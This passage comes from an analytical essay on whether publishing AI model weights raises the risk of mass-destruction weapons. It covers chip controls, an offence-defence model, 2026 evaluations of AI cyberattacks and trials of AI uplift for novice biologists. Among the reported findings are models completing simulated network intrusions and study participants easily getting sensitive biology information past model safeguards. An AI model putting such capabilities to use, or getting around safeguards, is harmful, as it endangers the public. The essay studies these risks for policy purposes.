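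In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records who receives each chip, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they can nuclear material, a weakness that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out. But a chip, unlike uranium, could estimate its location from the time that signals take to reach it from known places, and switch itself off if it were in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this to stop all smuggling.

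Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to watch chips, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The amount of plutonium needed for a given bomb design doesn't fall in this way, because physics determines it.

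Inspectors can see a data centre without knowing what it is being used for. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan avoided this difficulty for uranium by forbidding all enrichment plants outside international control. Governments can't easily apply that rule to data centres, because the same chips may serve a hospital one week and train a dangerous model the next. The civilian benefits of AI are also much harder to give up. Bostrom thinks scientists should avoid developing easier ways to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for the danger. A country that gave up frontier AI might lose new medicines and considerable economic growth.

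Deterrence may still work between states at this stage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government trying to dominate the world with AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat is credible only if the rivals notice the project in time and can damage it without starting a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think threats will be enough to deter terrorists and other unpredictable actors, so they want to prevent such actors from getting dangerous AI at all.

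### What happens to scarcity when the weights are public

Control of fissile material is effective largely because every bomb needs its own. A country that has made one bomb must produce or obtain more plutonium before it can make another. If a thief takes some, the owner has less, so inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what is left. Chips, by contrast, are needed in large numbers only to produce the first copy of an AI model. After that, anyone with the file can copy it without using up any material, and a thief can take a copy while leaving the original in place.

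Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, gives an idea of the difference in scale. Meta trained it on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and used about 31 million chip-hours. A slightly compressed version runs on one server with eight such chips. Running day and night, that server would have taken

31,000,000 ÷ (8 × 24 × 365) ≈ 440 years

to do the same amount of computing as the training. The server draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so no satellite will find it. The largest newer models may need several servers, but many useful ones run on a personal computer.

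Controls on chips can limit who trains a frontier model without limiting who uses one whose weights its developer has published. Hatz reports that some of the strongest supporters of chip controls accept that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that depend on hardware.

Computing power is still scarce after a model's weights are released. A person with one server can ask the model questions and retrain it a little, but can't run a million copies of it as a research institute. If finding a destruction-dominant technology took that much computing, most individuals couldn't do it even with the weights. They could rent more chips, but cloud companies could check their customers, much as banks do. This protection would last only until somebody with more computing power made the discovery and published the recipe.

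### From a design to a weapon

Building a nuclear weapon takes more than a design. The Livermore physicists designed a bomb, but they did not have to obtain plutonium, machine the parts or persuade several hundred people to run the plants. If AI gave everybody an adviser as good as those physicists, private groups would still lack the plutonium. Open AI therefore matters least for nuclear weapons, as long as the known ways of making fissile material remain so difficult. An AI that found a much easier way would change this, because the supply of fissile material depends on production methods as well as natural deposits.

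For other weapons, the same three obstacles of getting materials, equipment and practical skill may be much smaller. Bostrom points out that restricting materials doesn't work if too many parts of the economy need them, or if they are already everywhere when somebody discovers the danger. Laboratory equipment is easier to control when few places have it, but many universities and companies own the equipment for ordinary biology. Practical skill may be the best remaining protection, and researchers have begun to test how much of it AI can replace.

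Biological weapons also differ from bombs in that they can replicate themselves, as Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise. A nuclear terrorist needs more fissile material for each new explosion, whereas someone who makes a contagious pathogen may have to succeed only once. If so, material controls would have to stop the first batch. Companies that make DNA to order can help by checking what their customers order, but this works only against sequences they recognise as dangerous, and an AI might help to design a dangerous sequence that nobody has seen before.

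Advocates of openness who rely on material controls have to identify the material to be controlled. By the time of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, governments knew what material an atomic bomb required and roughly what kinds of mine and plant to look for. Neither advocates of openness nor advocates of restriction know whether weapons that haven't been discovered yet will require anything comparable. Every sufficiently destructive weapon may need some rare ingredient or large factory, in which case open AI research would be much less dangerous than the argument for restriction suggests. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, but one example can't establish a general rule.

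### What remains of Bohr's case

Bohr's argument for openness between governments applies fairly well to AI. States and companies that train frontier models in secret give their rivals reason to fear the worst, and none can count on a long lead. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that ideas in AI would leak even from laboratories as well guarded as Los Alamos, and rival teams would stay close behind. She also cites Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear treaties and argues that verification for AI could become about as manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the necessary methods in advance.

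The political conditions are less encouraging, because governments still disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a bomb could do. Hatz describes a study that contrasts the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. By analogy, the country ahead in AI would probably have to accept limits on itself before its rivals agreed to any.

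Bohr wanted governments to be able to see and check one another's projects. An AI laboratory can allow this by admitting foreign inspectors, without publishing its model weights. But inspectors might learn secrets worth stealing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules. They admit this is speculative, and each side would have to trust the inspecting system.

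The atomic scientists' belief that everyone could safely share the underlying science depended largely on the scarcity of fissile material. Published weights give people a working AI model, and what they can do with it depends on how hard it is to turn a design into a weapon. The scientists' case for open knowledge still applies where this is very hard, but if a weapon needs only common materials and modest skill, the same reasoning supports restricting the knowledge, or the AI that can supply it.

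Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Violations would be easy to detect, since an open release is public. But the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted other countries to have time to respond to a violation, and the release itself would put the dangerous capability out of anyone's control. Inspectors would therefore have to test the model before its release, while the developer still had the only copy.

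## Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

Testing a model before release can show what it would help people do, but the developer must still judge whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. A model that finds weaknesses in software may help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or help the hospital fix those weaknesses first. Advocates of open AI expect defenders to gain more, because far more people want to prevent attacks than to carry them out. But a small number of attackers could still have the advantage if one successful attack can do more harm than thousands of defenders can repair.

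### How much defence would have to improve

In the earlier risk model, the expected number of catastrophes in a year is *Nqs*, where *N* is the number of people with access, *q* is each person's yearly chance of attempting an attack and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose openness multiplies the number of attempts by *a* and divides the chance that each one succeeds by *d*. The expected number becomes

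(*a* × *Nq*) × (*s* ÷ *d*) = (*a* ÷ *d*) × *Nqs*.

Openness therefore lowers the risk only if the factor by which it reduces attackers' chance of success, *d*, is larger than the factor by which it multiplies the number of people willing and able to attack, *a*.

Openness reduces the expected number of successful attacks only if it cuts each attempt's chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the number of attempts. This condition is very demanding if openness creates most of the attackers. If the number of people with access rises from a hundred to a million, and the newcomers are just as likely to attack, there will be 10,000 times as many attempts. An attempt that used to succeed one time in ten would then have to succeed less than one time in 100,000. The condition is much easier to meet if most attackers would have had the ability anyway. If a release increases the number of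 attackers from 1,000 to 1,500, their chance of success has to fall by only a little more than a third.

Only the protection that comes from openness itself counts towards *d*. If a hospital could get the same help from a model on a company's servers, that help isn't a reason to publish the weights. The test leaves out other benefits of openness, such as new medicines, so a release that fails it may still be worthwhile when the attacks do limited harm.

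### What publication gives each side

Researchers argued about this in 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the weights of its larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Critics replied that secrecy was useless and that defenders needed the model. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which such a reply would be right.

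Publication helps attackers less if they would have made the discovery themselves or got it from one another. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who can build their own language model, but a small group of fraudsters probably can't build one. Many people who could follow a published method would also never have thought of it. Considering only the most capable attackers therefore underestimates how much publication helps attackers.

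Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong research groups, who can do the rest themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it, and weights help people who couldn't have paid for the training. Publishing the weights of an expensive model therefore enables many attackers who couldn't have made use of a scientific paper.

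Defenders gain most when publication tells them something they didn't know, when many of them will work on a solution, and when an effective solution exists. They also have to put the solution in place, which can take an afternoon if it means changing a website's code but would take years if it meant replacing every lock in a city. Large companies such as Facebook may gain little from publication because they employ many AI researchers and are often the most likely to find the problem on their own.

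Developers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think they should disregard this, along with the argument that a publication adds little to what is already available. They want each researcher to ask instead what the whole field should do. This is a good answer to laboratories that each excuse a release by pointing to the others, since all of them could hold back. It is less convincing when an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, because the field cannot withdraw it. The argument that a release adds little risk is therefore much stronger when it relies on what people can already download than when it relies on what a rival is expected to release.

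### From software flaws to pathogens

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. Attackers may well find it too, since software contains many flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. If the researcher tells the company that makes the browser, the company can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and most users' computers install it automatically. When the researcher later publishes the details, they are of little use to attackers against anyone who has updated. Openness works well here, as long as the company has time to fix the flaw before the details are published.

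Suppose a biologist discovers how to make a virus more dangerous. Few attackers could have discovered this on their own. Publication might help other scientists develop a vaccine, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine after decades of research. Even when scientists have a vaccine, factories have to make it and people have to agree to take it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be right if an effective treatment could be ready in reasonable time, so whether openness helps defenders more depends on the disease as well as the field of research.

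This difference also exists outside biology. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy except to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because they couldn't update every installed lock the way a company can patch its software. Nuclear research is a clearer case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

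Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research resembles the browser flaw. Several teams that published language models after GPT-2 justified doing so with arguments from computer security. One group at the University of Washington built Grover, a model for writing fake news, and released it partly because it could also detect fake news. But when the group used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

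AI misuse may also exploit ordinary habits that people don't want to change, such as recognising each other by voice. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. A program that checked every call would be expensive, intrude on privacy and sometimes flag a real caller as fake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They have no count of such cases, but their reasoning does show that the success of openness in computer security isn't enough to establish that openness in AI is safe.

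Even when AI is used to attack software, publishing a model differs from publishing a flaw. A report of one flaw lets the software's maker fix it, whereas a model that is good at finding flaws lets its users look for them in everybody's software, and no single patch can fix them all.

### What happens as both sides invest more

Better AI tools can help both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides invest more in a conflict, the extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

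One of their examples is a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless, since the enemy can walk round it, but a wall along the whole border may keep the enemy out, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value. In 1940 Germany invaded France around the end of the Maginot Line, fortifications that the French had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have done considerably better. The Allied landings in Normandy succeeded partly because the Germans had to spread their troops over the many beaches where the Allies might have landed.

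Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has *F* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender patches everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of these is

*A* × (1 − *D* ÷ *F*).

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 of them, the attacker has about 9 that still work. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number drops back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. Giving everyone a better tool therefore helps attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

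This is a real reason to hope that AI will eventually make software much safer, though an attacker who needs only one way in is still dangerous when there are nine. The calculation assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. New flaws help the attacker, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers add them. The defender must also match the attacker's effort, which a small charity that uses old software may be unable to do.

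Garfinkel and Dafoe identify two conditions that matter most for defence to win in the end. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, and the defender must be able to protect every point. A warship defending itself against missiles probably can't meet the second condition. If it fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target, then on average 1 missile in 10 gets through, or 100 in 1,000, so the ship is worse off when both sides fire more. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Drones that hover and coordinate might be able to form one, but this is uncertain.

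They leave pathogens to later work, but their conditions suggest what a defence against pathogens would need. Relying on a separate vaccine for every pathogen that somebody might design would leave an unlimited number of gaps. Clean indoor air would be a better defence, since a good filter can remove many airborne viruses, including ones nobody has identified. It would do nothing about a disease that spread through food or touch.

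### Why leaders may be able to prepare defences

Attackers and defenders rarely get a new ability at the same time. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such savings to cheaper chips and better training methods, and distinguish two effects of the savings. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies that were already ahead, can reach a higher level for the same money.

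Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it halves every year. A group with $1 million could train such a model after about seven years, and a person with $1,000 after about seventeen. By the time the group catches up, $100 million buys the leading company as much performance as $10 billion would have bought at the start, so the company, which reached the ability first, has probably moved on to something better.

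This gives the leaders time to prepare. They could use their best models to find flaws in important software before others can exploit them with weaker models. If the software's owners install the patches in time, many people may later be able to attack, but with much less chance of success. In the test's terms, *a* rises but *d* may rise faster. Pilz and colleagues add that companies may not build such defences without government contracts, and that a defensive system might need permission to act inside sensitive networks or read private messages.

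The leading developers' advantage can also shrink. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a rich company's program can't be much better than a small one's. If dangerous abilities have a similar ceiling, weaker developers will catch up with the leaders. The leaders may still have enough chips to run many more copies of their models, which helps if defence consists mainly of searching through a lot of code, but helps less if no defence exists. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

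Publishing the weights removes the cost of training, so the person with $1,000 doesn't have to wait seventeen years. If the model is a leading one, defenders lose the time they would have had to prepare. In a field where defence works, it is much safer to release an older model after defenders have used a better one to prepare. How much time they have depends on how quickly other developers catch up and whether anyone steals the weights.

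### Cyber attacks and defences in 2026

AI models became much better at attacking computer networks between 2024 and 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack took 32 steps. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed almost ten. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, using more computing.

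The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can take over a poorly defended network, but not how often it would succeed against a well-defended one. Many real organisations are poorly defended, however. In July 2026, models also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, though these were closed models belonging to OpenAI.

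Defenders made measurable gains in the same months. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search the code of the Firefox browser for two weeks and found 22 security flaws, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated highly serious. Anthropic also spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have the model turn such flaws into attacks. Two attempts worked, but only with some of the browser's usual protections switched off. In April Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

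These are the companies' own figures, but the fixes are real, and they fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's account of how heavy investment comes to favour defence. They don't show that Firefox has reached that stage, because nobody knows how many flaws remain or how many of the 271 an attacker would have found. Firefox is an unusually favourable case because it has a skilled security team and updates itself on most computers. A hospital scanner may run the same software for ten years, and a volunteer who maintains a small program may not have time to check hundreds of reports. A patch can even help attackers for a while, since they can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

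Mozilla's success is not evidence for publishing weights, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release and given it first to selected organisations that look after important software. Defenders benefited from having early access while most attackers had none. Hugging Face's need for an open-weight model after the July attack does support publishing weights, but a better system for giving defenders access could have met much of that need without giving attackers the same model.

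Nobody has measured *a* or *d* for a particular release. Researchers would need to know how many people used the published model for attacks they couldn't otherwise have carried out, and how many attacks failed because defenders had the model. The 2026 results show that both attackers and defenders can gain a great deal, and that defenders of well-maintained software can do so quickly. They don't show which side gains more across all the software people rely on.

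### Defensive acceleration

Some advocates of open technology accept that defence won't win automatically and want to help it win. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier, as long as they don't depend on giving a central authority more power. The name stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

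He illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine at any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers find the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and this is enough for the outbreak to die out. Nobody has to know in advance which virus will appear or who will release it, and no government has to force people to cooperate.

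Buterin wants defence to be decentralised because the people in charge may be the source of the danger. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. But he also criticises people who want to decentralise AI without caring about defence. If attack remains easier, he expects either a catastrophe or a ruler who offers protection and never gives up power. So his argument for openness depends on changing the offence-defence balance, and he doesn't claim that openness alone will change it.

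It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles. It protects the country that has it, but may also make that country more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. A vaccine is more clearly defensive, yet an army that had vaccinated its own side could release the disease against everyone else. Nielsen also notes that Bostrom, in a 2002 paper on the subject, recommended getting superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks, whereas few people today would call it a defensive technology. Air filters and flame-retardant buildings are much safer choices, since it is hard to see how anyone could attack with them.

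Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object that defensive acceleration would have to work in every relevant domain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Since threats won't deter terrorists who are willing to die, societies would need an actual defence against each weapon. They expect some technologies, including biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to defend against.

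One missing defence may be enough for disaster, however well the others work. Suppose five kinds of weapon could cause a catastrophe, and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding an adequate defence against each. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all five defences is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

The objection doesn't prove that defence will fail, because Barnett and Scher rely on a judgement about future weapons and don't show that any of them will be impossible to defend against. They also concede that defensive acceleration might avoid some risks, and that strong controls on the supply of dangerous materials could make it more workable. Nor does defence need to block every attack. Each dangerous technology only has to fail one of the three conditions for destruction-dominance, for example because people can contain the harm at a price they can afford. But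 the objection does show that success in one field doesn't imply safety in general, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who would release a powerful model before the defences exist.

Buterin takes the criticism about timing most seriously. Superintelligence might arrive within five or six years, whereas clean air in every building could take decades. If so, he would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. Liability would fall first on users, then on the companies that offer or develop the models, and perhaps on the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. This would give those owners a strong reason to secure their equipment, though it wouldn't deter a government's army or an attacker who expects to die.

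Although he is a leading advocate of decentralised defence, if liability wasn't enough he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give the world time to prepare. Industrial AI chips might need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep working, and no approval could favour one country's chips over another's. He would exempt consumer hardware so that people's laptops didn't contain a kill switch. This would slow the training of new models, but people could still run small published ones at home.

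### Why cyber results do not settle biology

Software is unusually easy to defend because a patch costs almost nothing to copy. AI could make vaccine design much faster, but the vaccine would still need to go through safety trials, be manufactured and be delivered.

Finding a danger also helps defenders more in software than in biology. A company can attack a copy of its own program millions of times without hurting anyone, and when it finds a flaw, its programmers usually know what to change. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus deadlier may have no idea how to treat the disease, and the experiment could cause an outbreak. A program has a limited number of flaws, and its owner can rewrite it in a safer programming language, whereas nobody can redesign the human body to remove its weaknesses.

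Damage from a cyberattack can also be easier to undo than damage from a pathogen. A company can often restore stolen or damaged files from backups, though it can't make leaked secrets private again, and an attack on a power station could kill people. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has finished, and the deaths it causes can't be undone. A defence that fails one time in a hundred may be good enough for a bank, but not against a pathogen that can spread from a single release.

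Biology gives defenders some advantages. A disease usually takes weeks to spread around the world, whereas a malicious program can do so in minutes. An attacker also has to produce a physical agent that survives and spreads, which is much harder to test at home than code. These advantages could make open AI safer than the lack of a vaccine suggests, but the number of flaws AI has fixed in Firefox isn't evidence of how large the advantages are.

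## Whether AI is bringing mass destruction within one person's reach

Anyone who wants to start an epidemic has to make and handle a physical agent, and researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps beginners with that kind of work. The case for restricting access to a model depends on there being people who could make a weapon with it but not without it. Showing that the model can talk knowledgeably about viruses isn't enough. The case also depends on AI helping people find new dangers as well as known ones, and on somebody using them.

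### What a release adds to existing risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open model's marginal risk as the amount by which it raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already create. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison and the same instructions are in any library, the marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks.

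*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. The analyst describes the threat, estimates how large it would be without open models, and examines the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of what releasing the weights would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues thought earlier researchers had disagreed so much partly because each had covered different steps. Someone who shows only that a model can describe a dangerous procedure, for example, hasn't established what people could have found without it.

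In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, so their finding is now mostly of historical interest. Their method is still useful, but the result depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose 5 per cent of beginners can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 8 per cent with existing AI models, and 9 per cent with a new open-weight model. AI has added four percentage points in total, but the marginal risk of the new release is only one point.

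Small additions can accumulate. If each release multiplies the success rate by 1.1, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Uplift trials avoid this problem by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. This measures the total effect of AI, which is more useful for judging whether the danger is growing.

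### What AI adds on a computer

AI does very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use this ability. They gave difficult problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, to be solved on a computer in up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Those with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the beginners had become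 as good as experts.

The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help, which suggests that people weren't getting the most out of them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. AI clearly helps beginners with biology tasks done on a screen. But OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) warns that tests built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

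### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without a teacher on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

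On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person in groups of this size could easily be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result fits AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters about as well as it fits AI more than doubling it.

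The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and skilled forecasters also overestimated the novices, predicting that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it.

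Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent. The model uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it depends on more assumptions, and the team chose this analysis only after seeing the results.

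*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if a large effect means a fivefold increase, which lies well outside the interval. But the interval includes a doubling, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a weapon. It also includes no effect and a negative effect. The trial therefore neither establishes nor rules out that mid-2025 models gave beginners much help in the laboratory.

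Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants worked in a laboratory that someone else had set up and stocked, and they did the tasks separately. A lone attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project, all in secret. But a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks, and about one in fifteen beginners managed the central tasks without AI. Lack of knowledge is therefore a serious but not absolute obstacle, and access to laboratories and materials remains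 important.

### Whether hands-on skill was the obstacle

The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from a text. If this is the main obstacle, better AI may not help much. But a reanalysis of the trial by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, suggests that bad advice also kept the effect small.

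Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined a decision that participants could make entirely on a computer before starting one of the laboratory tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the practical work looked like the main difficulty. But the participants' notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate for the practical work was therefore as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 out of 56).

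The people who chose correctly may have been more able than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have produced the same success rate for everyone. Still, the models often recommended the wrong thing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. The researchers think a new trial could find greater uplift.

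Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, or one that measures how much AI helps experts in the laboratory. Experts may benefit more than beginners because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The risk may rise less than the uplift because part of the risk already comes from accidents and skilled people.

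### Evidence about open-weight models

Hong and colleagues used closed models with the companies' safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous answers, turned off. The participants therefore had roughly the help they would have got from an equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, as the International AI Safety Report estimated, a person can probably now download a model about as good as those in the trial. The trial may be a better guide to today's open models than to today's best closed ones.

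Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven leading closed and open-weight models on a different skill, choosing and using specialised biological software. Such software can help biologists design and analyse proteins, but most of it takes expertise to use. Many of the models scored around 80 per cent when asked which program suited a particular purpose, but did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could often operate the software, though most did so unreliably, and giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help.

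The leading closed models often refused questions that involved some danger, or a filter blocked their answers. This is evidence that safeguards on closed models make a difference, at least when the user doesn't try to get round them. But Lee and colleagues tested models working by themselves, so they did not measure how much an open-weight model adds to what a person can do.

### What developers report about stronger models

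Without newer trials, most of the evidence about the strongest models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic has one threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with developing new ones (CB-2). Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It says the judgement on CB-2 is much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

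In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion, with some uncertainty, about Mythos 5.1. It did so again in November for Mythos 5.2, after asking teams of experts to use the model on two research scenarios. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The model seems to save experts a lot of time, but it doesn't yet seem to give them a workable plan.

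These are a company's judgements about its own product. Anthropic could lose customers if it found that a model was too dangerous to sell, though it also has a reputation for caution to protect. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what score would have changed its mind. The group MCNAIR independently assessed the public evidence behind the September decision, and criticises Anthropic for depending on tests that take a lot of human work.

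The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now describes one that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks considerably harder to meet, so a rating below CB-2 is less reassuring than it would have been under the old wording.

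Even Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced groups, so it doesn't show that one person could make a catastrophic weapon. The warning still matters for open release because it describes the model without its safeguards, which anyone with the weights could remove. The premise that open access multiplies the number of capable people is therefore well supported for computer work but weakly supported for laboratory work. The evidence on how far 2026 models have changed what people can do in the laboratory is mostly self-reported tests and informed guesses.

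### Whether AI can uncover new technologies

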